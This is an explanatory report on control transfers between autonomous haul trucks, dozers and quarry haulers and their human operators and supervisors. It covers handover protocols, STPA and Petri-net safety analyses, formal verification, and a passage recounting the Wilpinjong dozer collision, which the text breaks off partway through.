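# Transferring control between autonomous machines, onboard operators and remote supervisors on construction and mining sites

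## Who can control a machine on a mixed site

A heavy machine on a mine or construction site may take commands from its own automation, a person in its cab or a person at a distant console. Many sites are mixed, meaning that driverless machines share roads and work areas with machines that people drive, and control of a single machine can change hands several times in a shift. *Control authority* is the right, enforced by the control system, to command a machine's movement at a given moment. A *transfer* is any change in who or what holds that right. A machine's *mode*, such as manual, tele-remote, semi-autonomous or autonomous, determines whose commands it follows. Transfers are a safety problem because people can be wrong about the mode of a machine that may weigh several hundred tonnes.

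### One truck, one night

At the start of a night shift in an open pit, an empty haul truck pulls out of the parking area with no one aboard. The fleet control system, the central software that assigns tasks and routes, has sent it to an excavator and reserved the stretch of road ahead of it, called its *permission line*. People drive water carts, graders and light vehicles on the same roads, and a screen in each cab shows them the truck and its permission line. The truck loads, hauls, dumps and returns. In *Cat Command for Hauling*, the Caterpillar dealer Hawthorne Cat advertises trucks that do all of this, and report for maintenance, without an operator on board.

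Around midnight the truck stops on a ramp. A trailer carrying wireless equipment has failed and a light vehicle nearby has dropped off the network, so the system projects a protective bubble around the vehicle that the truck is not allowed to enter. The truck is now in *exception mode*, which means its brakes are on but it may move off by itself when the cause clears. It can look broken down to someone standing on the ramp. Two operators at a Western Australian mine were about to board trucks in this mode when the trucks drove forward, according to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, then the state's mines regulator.

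The control room operator first *suspends* the truck, which keeps it stopped until a person releases it. A field crew drives out and checks the lights that show the truck's mode. One of them gets into the cab, switches to manual and drives the truck to a service bay, where technicians inspect it. A driver then parks it back inside the autonomous area and gets out. The crew check that the ground around it is clear and report this by radio. The control room acknowledges, and the fleet control system sends the truck back to the excavator.

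Control authority did not change with the truck's visible movements. The automation still had it during the first stop on the ramp. After the suspension, nobody had it until the driver switched to manual.

### Modes and roles

In *manual operation*, the operator drives the machine from the cab. In *line-of-sight remote control*, the operator stands within sight of the machine and uses a portable controller. In *tele-remote operation*, the operator sits at a distant console and relies on cameras and instruments.

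The New South Wales Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) follows the international standard ISO 17757. Under that standard, a machine in *autonomous mode* performs every safety-critical and mining function of its defined operation without operator interaction, though a person may still give it a destination. In *semi-autonomous operation*, the machine carries out only a set task on its own, and a person sets it up, watches and intervenes.

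Some Australian coal mines use bulldozers in the semi-autonomous mode to push waste rock. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes how the operator assigns a dozer to a strip of ground, called a slot, and drives the first push by tele-remote control. The dozer then repeats the push alone until it finishes the job or completes 12 passes, when the operator must reconnect. One person may run up to four dozers this way, switching between driving and supervising.

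Sources use these terms differently. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from DMIRS's predecessor, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, uses "autonomous" to include semi-autonomous machines. The automation supplier ASI, quoted in Construction Briefing's *Will jobsites be fully autonomous in the future?*, classifies systems partly by staffing, with one operator per machine in teleoperation and one person overseeing a fleet in autonomy. By that test, a dozer operator with four machines is running an autonomous fleet, even while driving one of them manually.

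The people involved have roles that sometimes overlap. A cab operator drives from the seat. A *remote operator* drives from a distance, either within sight of the machine or at a console. A *remote supervisor* watches one or more automated machines from a distance and can intervene. The control room operator, or controller, runs the fleet control system and in effect supervises the whole truck fleet remotely, but usually cannot steer a truck. The field crew work on the ground inside the autonomous area. They include recovery drivers, maintenance technicians and the operators of staffed machines such as dozers. Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line* describes customer training for technicians and machine operators as well as control room staff.

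A person in the cab is not necessarily the driver. For example, a "check driver" may ride in an autonomous truck while calibrating it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists passengers, observers and technicians aboard an operating autonomous vehicle among the risks a mine should assess.

Reports differ on how many machines one person oversees. Komatsu argues in *What people and skills are required for a FrontRunner AHS operation?* that a staffed truck working around the clock needs five operators, while an autonomous fleet needs one controller per shift. The Chinese supplier CiDi claims around 100 trucks per operator, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a controller who had about 25 trucks, with one coworker to help plan the trucks' work, and who called the job "relentless". Komatsu and CiDi both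 sell these systems, and neither counts the field crew.

### The fleet control system and its wireless link

The onboard automation steers, brakes and detects obstacles. The fleet control system assigns each truck a destination and the stretch of road it may use. It needs an up-to-date map of the mine and the position of every vehicle in the area, so staffed vehicles carry equipment that broadcasts their position. This equipment also displays the trucks' intended paths.

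All of this depends on radio. The Department of Mines and Petroleum asks mine designers to consider the link's delay and bandwidth, lost data packets, the time a machine takes to switch between wireless cells, and whether there is a backup. Autonomous trucks stop when they lose the link. Stopping is safe, but it leaves a truck standing on a haul road and often a job for the field crew, so a weak network causes transfers of control. At the mine in DMIRS's report, the failure of one trailer sent a crew out. Tele-remote work is affected more directly, because the driver's view travels over the same network. In a field study in *Track 8*, frequent Wi-Fi dropouts kept control room loader operators from working consistently on the days of the visit.

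The control room can be far from the mine. Rio Tinto's controllers work near Perth Airport, more than 1,500 km from the company's iron ore mines in the Pilbara region, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. A controller there can redirect a truck but has to learn from someone in the pit whether a ramp is wet. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that moving controllers off site makes it harder for them and workers in the pit to maintain a shared understanding of what is happening.

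### Driving, assigning, stopping and permitting entry

People on a site speak loosely of being "in control" of a machine, and the phrase can mean four different powers.

In this subject, control authority means driving, the direct command of a machine's movement. Assigning tasks means deciding where the machine goes next and what it does there. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a control room operator at a Western Australian mine directing a truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The operator assigned the manoeuvre, and the truck's automation drove it. In *Towards industrial autonomy*, Berger and Malm (2025) make a similar distinction. They propose rating a machine's driving and its handling of material separately from the operation of the fleet and the mission of the whole site, because one site can be highly automated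 in some respects and manual in others. The proposal lacks worked-out criteria for the fleet and site levels, but the separation fits actual mines well.

The division of control is not always clear, because someone who cannot steer a truck can still raise its tray. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that controllers at one mine had to tip a truck's load remotely when its assigned dump had failed.

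Far more people can stop a machine than can drive it, and those who can stop it cannot necessarily restart it. According to Hawthorne Cat, each person who enters the area of a Caterpillar system carries a portable stop device. The control room and the truck's own sensors can also stop a truck. A person triggers an *emergency stop* to end a dangerous movement, and someone must reset it deliberately. The system triggers a *proximity stop* when two machines, or a machine and a person, come within a set distance.

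Both people and autonomous trucks need permission to enter an area. People ask the control room before they go in among autonomous machines, and the fleet control system uses permission lines to grant trucks access to sections of road. An *avoidance zone* is a digitally bounded area that can limit both where automated machines may work and who may enter. Field crews in a light vehicle can also lock trucks out of an area. At one mine, driverless trucks drove into active work areas that crews had forgotten to lock.

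The usual distribution of the four powers is as follows, though makers and sites differ in the detail.

| Mode | Drive | Assign tasks | Stop | Permit entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Cab operator | Control room or shift supervisor, with much left to the driver | Cab operator | Control room inside an autonomous area; site traffic rules elsewhere |
| Line-of-sight remote | Remote operator near the machine | Shift supervisor | Remote operator | Whoever manages the work area |
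| Tele-remote | Remote operator at a console | Control room or shift supervisor | Remote operator; field crew where they carry stop devices | Control room |
| Semi-autonomous | Onboard automation during the set task; remote operator otherwise | Remote supervisor | Remote supervisor; onboard automation; field crew where they carry stop devices | Remote supervisor or control room |
| Autonomous | Onboard automation | Fleet control system, under the control room operator | Control room operator; onboard automation; field crew with stop devices | Control room operator; field crew, by locking an area |

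A transfer can move one of these powers without the others. A driver who takes over a truck to recover it gains the power to drive but not the right to use the road ahead, which the fleet control system may already have assigned to another truck. In 2018, a worker in Western Australia drove a recovered truck up a ramp onto road already assigned to another truck, and the two collided.

### Why people keep having to take over

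Better automation would remove some transfers, but probably not all of them. Technicians must calibrate and test a truck after repairs, scheduled maintenance and component upgrades. Machines need fuel and water, and when they break down, sometimes in the middle of a road, someone has to move them. Digging also changes the shape of the pit, and the Department of Mines and Petroleum warns mines to capture changes to a work area before switching it between manual and autonomous operation, because the system's map may no longer match the ground. The NSW Resources Regulator lists inspections, road maintenance and operator changes on staffed machines as further reasons for people to be inside the zone.

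Automation cannot do some tasks, such as the dozer's first push. When the trade magazine Australia's Mining Monthly reported on an incident at the Goonyella coal mine, no manufacturer had managed to automate loading, so the excavator working among the driverless trucks still had an operator. Evans quotes the mining technology researcher Li Binghao, who expects underground mines to stay semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future because they are complex and the technology is limited.

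After the boarding near miss, DMIRS told mines to consider moving stranded trucks by tele-remote control or by having them follow another vehicle. Either method would save the crew from climbing into the cab, but tele-remote recovery still transfers control of the truck to a console.

### The scale in mining and in construction

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the number of autonomous haul trucks on surface mines at 5,684 in July 2026, of which 3,843 were in China. The total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still run with a driver, so the number running driverless may be lower. A year earlier, China had 2,090, Australia 1,024, Canada 344 and Chile 208, according to GlobalData figures published by the trade site Mining Technology. China's count rose by about 84% in those twelve months. The projection that Burgess-Limerick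 and colleagues cited in 2024 was for a little over 1,800 trucks worldwide by the end of 2025. GlobalData counted more than 3,800 during that year, although the two counts may use different definitions of an autonomous truck.

Suppliers' figures also show large numbers of autonomous trucks in use. CiDi alone reported shipping more than 1,900 trucks by August 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*), and Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous truck of the largest class in April. At Roy Hill in Western Australia, the owner converted all 78 haul trucks to run without drivers, and that fleet has now moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, 2026, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*).

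Autonomous, autonomous-ready and tele-remote machines made up an estimated 4.2% of the world's haul trucks, surface drills, underground trucks and underground loaders in late 2025, and ten mines had 30% of them (Robarts, 2025, *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*). Even a mine with a fully driverless truck fleet usually keeps people in its water carts, graders and light vehicles.

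Nobody appears to publish a comparable count for construction, and the tonnages suggest that automation there is at a much earlier stage. In January 2026, Heidelberg Materials announced that autonomous Komatsu and Caterpillar trucks had hauled more than two million tons of limestone at its quarry in Lake Bridgeport, Texas (Construction Executive, *Hands Off, Hard Hats On*, 2026). *Full Self Hauling* (Borrás, 2026) reports that Volvo's autonomous trucks and mining machines had reached three million tonnes by September. Both are hauling operations, much closer to mining than to putting up a building.

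The gap has much to do with how the sites differ. A mine operator owns the roads, sets the traffic rules, restricts access and can train everyone who comes in, and the trucks repeat the same routes, as Nordqvist points out. One company can therefore both authorise entry and enforce its decisions. On a building site, the layout may change from week to week, and a boundary can be wrong within days of being drawn. The people on foot may work for a dozen subcontractors in different trades, and few of them will have trained on the machine beside them.

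The machines also differ. Automation in mining began with trucks, which mostly need to follow a road. The start-up Bedrock Robotics has begun with excavators, which have six or more independent movements and dig in soil that varies from one bucket to the next. Construction Executive reports that the company's kit takes a couple of hours to fit and can be removed, so a contractor can run the same excavator with or without a driver. Komatsu's newest construction machines still have an operator in the cab but automate parts of the job, such as keeping an excavator centred over its trench. On those machines, the operator and the software share the same controls, and control can pass between them within a single digging cycle.

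## Handing a machine between fleet control and a remote operator

Volvo Construction Equipment's Electric Site was a research project in which driverless, battery-powered haulers worked in a quarry. Up to eight of these haulers, each called an HX, carried crushed rock from a movable crusher to a fixed one, and people drove the excavator and wheel loader that filled them. Either the fleet control system ("fleet control") or a remote operator with a handheld unit could command a hauler. According to Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, the unit could drive only one hauler at a time, and operators typically used it to start a hauler in the morning, take one out for repair or add one to a fleet already in production.

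The remote operator's handheld unit controls a hauler's movement directly, whereas fleet control sends a mission that the hauler's onboard system turns into movement, as Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat explain in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* (2020). Switching between the two therefore transfers control of movement between the onboard system and a person, and changes whose messages the hauler accepts. The SUCCESS Project Team (2020), a group from Mälardalen University, Volvo and a safety consultancy, chose this switch as one of its scenarios to study, alongside work on digital boundaries for the haulers.

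### The exchange, message by message

*A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2019) gives the fullest public account of this handover. It describes how a single hauler, HX 01, leaves the fleet and rejoins it.

| Message | Sender | Receiver | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request Control | Remote operator | Fleet control | None yet; HX 01 stays autonomous |
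| Reject Control | Fleet control | Remote operator | None; the exchange ends |
| Grant Control | Fleet control | Remote operator | Fleet control records HX 01 as remote-controlled |
| Approve Checkout | Fleet control | HX 01 | HX 01 switches from autonomous to remote, and the operator can drive |
| Give Control to FC | Remote operator | Fleet control | The handheld unit disconnects; fleet control records HX 01 as its own |
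| Take Control Back | Fleet control | HX 01 | HX 01 switches from remote to autonomous |

Fleet control also reports to a site server which haulers it has, so that the site operator in the control room can see them.

Fleet control, the handheld unit and the hauler each keep their own record of who controls the hauler. Fleet control lists the hauler as under its own control or remote-controlled, the handheld unit is connected or disconnected, and the hauler is in autonomous or remote mode. The three records agree in only two of the eight possible combinations. Some of the other six will occur briefly in every transfer, because three devices on a radio network cannot switch at the same instant.

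The protocol makes these disagreements hard to notice because none of the messages that Baumgart and colleagues describe goes from the hauler back to fleet control. Fleet control updates its record when it makes a decision, but the hauler changes mode when the message reaches it, which may not happen.

### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

Older safety methods mostly focus on broken parts. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, examines how each component of a machine could fail and what would result. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that grew out of the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson, instead identifies commands that can lead to accidents, including commands from equipment that is working correctly.

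1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could cause them. For the haulers, the losses were death or injury and damage to equipment. The four hazards were a hauler that fails to keep a safe distance from people, one that enters a dangerous area, one that squeezes somebody, and one that cannot slow down, stop or stay stopped.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who sends which command to whom. The table above covers most of it.
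3. They take each command in turn and ask whether it would cause a hazard if the sender failed to give it, gave it when it should not, gave it too early, too late or out of order, or held it for too short or too long a time. Each "yes" is an *unsafe control action*.
4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

"Request Control" is the simplest example of the method. If the request arrives late or never arrives, the hauler stays under fleet control and the operator waits, perhaps annoyed. An unintended request is dangerous because fleet control may grant it and check the hauler out without the remote operator noticing. The hauler may then enter an area where people work or squeeze someone already beside it.

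"Approve Checkout" is more dangerous. Suppose a hauler is on its way to the fixed crusher when a software fault or a transmission error produces this message. Nobody has asked for the hauler, so no handheld unit is connected to it. The hauler switches to remote mode anyway and stops accepting fleet control's commands. Unless it is designed to stop whenever it changes mode, it can keep moving with no controller. Baumgart and colleagues link all four hazards to this error.

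The emergency stop may not work on a hauler that is connected to neither fleet control nor a handheld unit. *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2021), which includes the group's later description of the site, explains that the site operator's button stops haulers connected to fleet control, while the button on the handheld unit stops the hauler connected to that unit.

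The 2019 study identified 15 unsafe control actions in a first brainstorming session and printed two of them. These are hypothetical ways the exchange could go wrong. STPA doesn't assign them probabilities, and another team could easily arrive at 12 or 20 by merging or splitting entries.

Some of the study's hazard ratings are also open to question. It rates a missing "Approve Checkout" as not hazardous, presumably because the hauler stays autonomous. But by then fleet control has already granted the request and recorded the hauler as remote-controlled. If its traffic management relies on that record, it will treat the hauler as remote-controlled while the hauler is still driving its mission autonomously. The printed table has no entry for an "Approve Checkout" that arrives too early or too late.

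Engineers have also used STPA on drill rig maintenance. A University of Queensland project, *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, compared STPA with two traditional methods and another method based on systems theory. Its case studies covered driverless haulage, automated longwall mining and remotely controlled processing plants.

### What STPA can miss

The Swedish group had already reported, in *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (2018), that STPA fell short when several independent machines work together. The 2019 study adds that STPA examines one command at a time and that its diagram does not show what state each device is in. It lists three kinds of fault that can be missed as a result.

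*Inconsistent states* occur when devices hold conflicting information about their shared situation, such as when a hauler is in autonomous mode while the handheld unit shows a connection. A *deadlock* is a standstill in which every device is waiting for a message that none of them will send. For example, a hauler could be waiting for a handheld unit to connect while the unit waits for a grant that fleet control sent but the network lost. An *unreachable safe state* exists in the design, but no sequence of messages leads to it from the machine's current state. For example, a hauler may have a "stopped" state but no way to enter it after a faulty checkout.

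To look for these faults, the authors turned to Petri nets.

### Petri nets

A Petri net is a diagram that can be run like a program. Its circles, called *places*, stand for states, and its rectangles, called *transitions*, stand for the events that change those states. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to places. Dots called *markers* on the places show which states currently hold.

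A transition can fire when each place that feeds it has enough markers. When it fires, it removes markers from those places and adds markers to the places its own arrows point to. Write M(p) for the number of markers on place p, I(p,t) for the number that transition t takes from p, and O(p,t) for the number it puts there. Then t can fire only if M(p) ≥ I(p,t) for every place p, and afterwards the count is

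M′(p) = M(p) − I(p,t) + O(p,t).

If no transition can fire, the net is in deadlock. In a timed Petri net, a transition takes a set time, so it can represent a message on a slow radio link.

The hauler's net has two places, "HX 01 Auto" and "HX 01 Remote", with a transition in each direction. A single marker sits on one of the two places and moves from Auto to Remote when the hauler leaves the fleet.

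Baumgart and colleagues drew separate nets for the hauler, the handheld unit and fleet control, and joined them so that an event in one could trigger an event in another. They started the joined net with the hauler under remote control and had the operator hand it back. As intended, fleet control's marker moved to the place for controlling HX 01, and the hauler's marker moved from Remote to Auto.

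They then ran the net for different numbers of cycles. One run ended in a deadlock with a marker on both of the hauler's places, which meant that the hauler was autonomous and remote-controlled at the same time in the model.

This could happen, for example, when a remote operator hands a hauler back by mistake and immediately asks for it again. By then, fleet control may already have sent the command to return to autonomous mode. A second command then follows the first, and the outcome depends on how the hauler handles the two. The authors could cause the fault deliberately by delaying messages to the hauler.

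### Two seconds of delay

The following timeline shows the fault, using invented delays. Every message takes 0.1 seconds, except that the network loses the first copy of "Take Control Back" and automatically resends it at 2.0 seconds.

| Time (s) | Event | Handheld unit | Fleet control's record | Hauler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The operator hands HX 01 back by mistake | Disconnected | Remote-controlled | Remote |
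| 0.1 | Fleet control accepts it and sends "Take Control Back"; the network loses the message | Disconnected | Own fleet | Remote |
| 0.5 | The operator notices and sends "Request Control" | Disconnected | Own fleet | Remote |
| 0.6 | Fleet control grants the request and sends "Approve Checkout" | Disconnected | Remote-controlled | Remote |
| 0.7 | The grant reaches the unit, and "Approve Checkout" reaches a hauler that is still in remote mode | Connected | Remote-controlled | Remote |
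| 2.1 | The second copy of "Take Control Back" arrives | Connected | Remote-controlled | Autonomous |

For more than a second everything appears normal, and the operator may already be driving. Then an old message arrives and the hauler stops accepting the operator's commands. It will accept commands from fleet control, but fleet control has the hauler recorded as under someone else's control and would not normally send any. Whether the hauler stands still or drives off depends on details outside the published model, such as whether it keeps its last mission in memory.

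The disagreement lasts because one message overtook another. On a network that always delivers messages in order, the same slip does less harm. Suppose both commands take two seconds to reach the hauler, which then switches to autonomous mode at 2.1 seconds and back to remote at 2.6. At 18 km/h it travels 2.5 metres in between, while the operator's unit shows a connection the whole time. The hauler could still hit someone standing close by, but the records end up in agreement.

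### How much the simulation proves

A real hauler would not be in both modes at once. The authors call this double state "not realistic" and treat it as a possible sign of a design flaw. They also reduced the hauler to two states for the paper, while Volvo's machine has more.

Another reason for caution is that part of the simulation's results may come from how the authors joined the nets. The hauler's net cannot produce the double state on its own, because it starts with one marker and each of its transitions removes one and adds one. The extra marker must have come in through the links to the other nets. To join the nets, the authors had to adjust how many markers each transition removes and adds, and they acknowledge that such adjustments can introduce errors. They also describe arguing for the correctness of the net as one of their main difficulties.

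Regardless of that detail, the underlying fault can occur whenever devices keep separate records and messages take time to arrive. The timeline above shows this without a Petri net. The extra marker is best read as a second command that has reached the hauler when the design has no rule for which of the two to follow.

However, the study goes too far in saying that STPA cannot find faults that involve combinations of commands or changes of state. Analysts using STPA ask, among other things, whether a command could come too late or out of order. An analyst who asked that about "Take Control Back" might well think of an operator who had since taken the hauler again. Running a model can reveal such a fault without anyone having to think of it first.

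The result has two other limits. The simulation shows that the fault can happen in the model, but not how often it would happen in a quarry. The authors also list unreachable safe states among the faults they want to catch, but their simplified hauler has no stopped state, so they could not use the model to test for this fault.

### Three possible repairs

Baumgart and colleagues recommend extra states, feedback on critical messages and safe states where necessary, but they do not work out how any of these would affect the fault. The following analysis is this report's own and applies three common measures to the timeline and the faulty checkout.

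**A stopped state between modes.** The hauler would stop at every change of mode and stay stopped until its new controller had connected and released it. This deals with the worst outcome of the faulty "Approve Checkout", because a hauler that might have kept moving would stop instead, though it would block the road. In the timeline, the late "Take Control Back" would stop the hauler while the operator was driving it.

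The three records would still not match. Fleet control would not release a hauler it had recorded as remote-controlled, and the operator could not release one that was waiting for fleet control, so the hauler would stay deadlocked until someone intervened. This is much better than a collision, but people approach a stopped hauler, and if the design let it leave the stopped state on a timer, it could start moving while they were beside it. A loaded machine also needs some distance to stop.

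Fleet control would number each change of control in sequence, and the hauler would ignore any command with a lower number than the latest it had accepted. If "Take Control Back" were number 41 and "Approve Checkout" number 42, the hauler would discard 41 when it arrived at 2.1 seconds, which would remove the lasting disagreement in the timeline.

Numbering the commands does not protect against lost messages. If the network lost command 42 and delivered 41, the hauler would go autonomous while fleet control recorded it as remote-controlled. Numbering would not prevent the faulty checkout either, because a software fault in fleet control would produce a command with a new, valid number. The half-second disagreement that occurs even when messages arrive in order would also remain. The designers would also have to make sure that the count survived a server restart, or the hauler might reject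 every new command as old.

With **acknowledgement before release**, whoever had control would keep it until the hauler confirmed the change. Fleet control would send "Take Control Back" at 0.1 seconds and leave its record unchanged until the hauler responded. When the operator's new request arrived at 0.6 seconds, the first change would still be unfinished, so fleet control would reject the request or make it wait. The next transfer could begin only after the hauler confirmed the first one at 2.2 seconds.

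This closes the gap between fleet control's record and the hauler's actual mode, which causes the fault. But the network can also lose the confirmation, and then the hauler will have switched without fleet control's record showing it. Confirming the confirmation doesn't solve this, since no finite exchange over an unreliable link can make both ends certain that they agree. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. In practice, the designers have to choose a time limit and decide what the hauler does when it runs out, and the sensible choice is to stop.

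Acknowledgement also works only if the old controller can still act during the wait. An operator who has pressed "give control" and put down the handheld unit is not driving, even if the protocol requires them to keep control until the handover is acknowledged.

The three measures cover different faults, and a sound design would need all of them. Even all three would not catch an operator's request for the wrong hauler, because that hauler would correctly stop, check the number and confirm.

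### Later designs for the quarry

The group's own later work adds confirmations. In 2021, Baumgart and colleagues compared two ways of taking a hauler out of the fleet.

In the first, the operator's unit requests a particular hauler from fleet control. Fleet control removes the hauler from the fleet, notifies it of the checkout, and sends the unit an acknowledgement. The unit then contacts the hauler directly, and the operator gets control only after the hauler approves the connection.

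In the second, the unit sends a request to the hauler, which then requests release from fleet control. Fleet control removes the hauler from the fleet and approves the request. The hauler then changes mode and sends an acknowledgement to the unit.

Both designs improve on the 2019 exchange because the hauler must respond before the operator can drive it. But in both, fleet control checks the hauler out of its system before anyone else has control of it, and the hauler never tells fleet control that it has switched. The authors warn that a hauler may end up checked out but not yet connected, at worst with no working emergency stop. They also warn that connecting too early gives the hauler two controllers at once.

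The second design needs fewer messages, so there is less to analyse, but it lets a faulty hauler check itself out of the fleet without anyone requesting it.

The 2021 analysis also covers the risk of connecting the operator to the wrong hauler. A single corrupted digit in the hauler's identification could cause this, perhaps connecting the operator to a machine that a technician is working on. On a scale from 1 to 10, the authors rated failures that endanger people at 9 and failures that stop production at 6. They analysed only the takeover, but the 2019 fault begins with a hand-back, and neither design shows how a hand-back would work.

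*A Model-Based Approach to Document a System-of-Systems*, by Baumgart and Punnekkat, describes part of the return to fleet control. It gives the hauler four states: standby, remote-controlled, autonomous and safe. After start-up the hauler waits in standby. An operator then drives it into position by remote control, and fleet control may take it only when the site operator approves. Requiring this approval between the hand-back and the first autonomous movement should catch some mistaken hand-backs. If the site operator or the driver of the excavator or wheel loader presses an emergency stop, the haulers halt, apply their parking brakes and enter the safe state. The paper's takeover sequence still goes from autonomous to remote control with no stop in between.

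Research on road vehicles offers some support for stopping a machine before a remote operator takes control. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out a takeover process, drawn from expert interviews, in which the vehicle manoeuvres into a safe state before the remote operator takes over. It describes a seamless switch without that manoeuvre as still unexplored.

Baumgart and colleagues report that their structured analysis identified many risks they might otherwise have overlooked, and they give the remote takeover as their example.

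### Formal verification of mode switching

A simulation tries some of the ways a system can behave, while *formal verification* uses mathematics to establish whether a rule holds for every behaviour the model allows. Baumgart and Punnekkat write that it will be necessary to show that the haulers' linked states are free from deadlocks and undiscovered inconsistencies, but they do not carry out this verification.

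The rule they would need is short, and engineers in the Finnish nuclear industry wrote a version of it for a plant control system: G ¬(MODE_A ∧ MODE_B), which means that the two modes may never be set at the same time. They tested the design against it with a *model checker*, a program that searches all the states a model can reach. The design had 57 function blocks and about 550 million reachable states, and it broke the rule, according to *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, which draws on work published in 2017. This suggests that the hauler's double state in the quarry result is realistic, since a control system designed for a real plant could also have two modes set that were supposed to exclude each other.

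The closest recent work to a proof of a handover concerns trains. *HpC* (2025) presents a mathematical language for systems that combine software with physical movement, and uses it to verify how one section of a railway passes control of a train to the next. When the train crosses a set point, the old section sends a request and waits. If the answer is yes, it sends the new section the train's position, speed and acceleration. The new section takes control only after that. *HpC* covers a successful and a failed handover, with bounded physical disturbances to the train.

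Unlike any of the quarry designs, the railway protocol keeps the old controller in charge until the new one has accepted control. It also passes on data about the machine's motion, so the new controller has this when it takes over. But both controllers in the protocol are computers on fixed infrastructure, whereas a remote operator needs time to look at the camera feed or the machine, and may have requested control by mistake.

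Other work verifies modes within one machine. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), the specification for a robot's safety software assigns a speed command to each radiation reading: 2 for green, 1 for amber and 0 for anything worse. A tool can then check that the software never produces a sequence of events outside the specification. The check ignores timing, so it would miss a late message. A program that does nothing would also pass, so the check cannot rule out deadlock.

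A proof about a model holds for the machine only if the model matches it, and the two-state hauler shows how much the two can differ. Two recent projects monitor the real system as it runs. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines a proof about a driving controller with checks that the software behaves as the model does. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues put a monitor aboard a parcel delivery vehicle that can transfer control to a remote safety driver, and tested it in the laboratory and on a test field. Neither project covers the quarry's hand-back and second request.

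Mälardalen University's later work on construction machines, *When Machines Work Together* (2026), describes a simulated digger, loader and transporter that must follow explicit rules, such as allowing only one machine at a time on a shared resource and shutting down safely after any violation. The machines broke a rule in 20–30% of runs without a learned coordination strategy and in none with it. The university calls the learned behaviour provably safe, but the figures it gives come from repeated simulation. The rules it lists govern how machines work with one another and do not cover a person taking over.

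The closest thing to a working version of the missing protocol is the switching logic that Ryberg, Moss and colleagues (2026) built for a small passenger ferry in *Tillförlitlig och säker växling mellan manuell, fjärrstyrd och autonom styrning*, a bachelor's thesis from Gothenburg. A person aboard, a person ashore or an autopilot can steer the ferry. One central unit decides every transfer and allows only one active station at a time. The stations exchange confirmations before a switch and send a regular heartbeat signal to show that they are still available. The design covers cases where two requests arrive at once, the new station fails to confirm, or the old one does not release control. After a critical fault, the ferry drops anchor so that it does not drift without a controller.

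The students tested the logic in simulation but did not prove it correct, and they point out that the whole system would fail if the central unit did. They leave a minimum time between transfers for later work. In the quarry, the operator who had just handed back a hauler would then have to wait before asking for it again, which would prevent the fault as long as the wait was longer than the slowest message took to arrive.

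## One remote supervisor, several machines

At Volvo's quarry, a remote operator could drive only one hauler at a time. A supervisor of semi-autonomous dozers may oversee four, and control of each passes back and forth between the supervisor and the dozer's automation throughout the shift.

### How dozers share a supervisor

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes how one supervisor runs several dozers in parallel slots at Wilpinjong, a Peabody Energy mine near Mudgee in New South Wales. The supervisor drives a dozer's first push by tele-remote control to "stamp the terrain", then starts the mission, which transfers control to the dozer's automation, and moves on to set up another dozer. After 12 passes without intervention, the first dozer cannot continue until the supervisor reconnects.

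A dozer may need attention much sooner. If it fails to move as expected, it registers a fault and waits for the supervisor to select it and restart the mission. The supervisor can also select any dozer at any time and override its mode.

The main screen shows four camera views from the selected dozer. A side panel has two small views from each of the others.

The 12-pass rule limits how long a dozer can work without contact from a person. It does not require anyone to watch the passes in between, so the supervisor may be driving a different dozer during them.

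Mines accept having one remote supervisor oversee several machines because it keeps more machines working. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that supervisors at the Lake Vermont coal mine trained on two dozers and gradually worked up to four, and that utilisation rose by 25%.

### The collision at Wilpinjong

Wilpinjong started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015, went to three in 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. On 27 May 2019, the fourth was in maintenance, and a trainee was supervising the other three while an experienced operator gave instruction.

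A person drove a 120-tonne Hitachi excavator in the same area, clearing the ground behind the slots at the foot of the highwall (the steep face of unmined rock) and piling the material into a *windrow*. This low bank of earth separated the excavator from the dozers, which reversed towards it before each push. Normally the dozers worked in one half of the area while the excavator cleaned up the other, and then they swapped.

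The area was about 300 metres by 135 metres, with 30 slots and two digital boundaries. The outer boundary raised an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave. The excavator stayed inside both all shift, so neither could have helped.

The excavator was also missing from the supervisor's map. It had never had the positioning equipment the dozers used, and a damaged boom sensor had disabled its other tracking unit. Its operator relied on the radio and his eyesight, but piles of excavated material blocked his view of the dozers.

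At the start of the shift, he saw a windrow behind slot 16. At about 10.30 am, a production supervisor and a pit examiner inspected the area, and the supervisor sent him up to build a bank along the top of the highwall. He refuelled and stopped for a meal at about 12.30 pm.

After the break, he told the trainee and the trainer that he would scrape loose rock off the highwall and then move to the southern end. They did not discuss where each dozer was working. He believed all three dozers had moved south while he was eating. Two were there, but the third, DZ2003, was working in slot 16, about 50 metres from the others.

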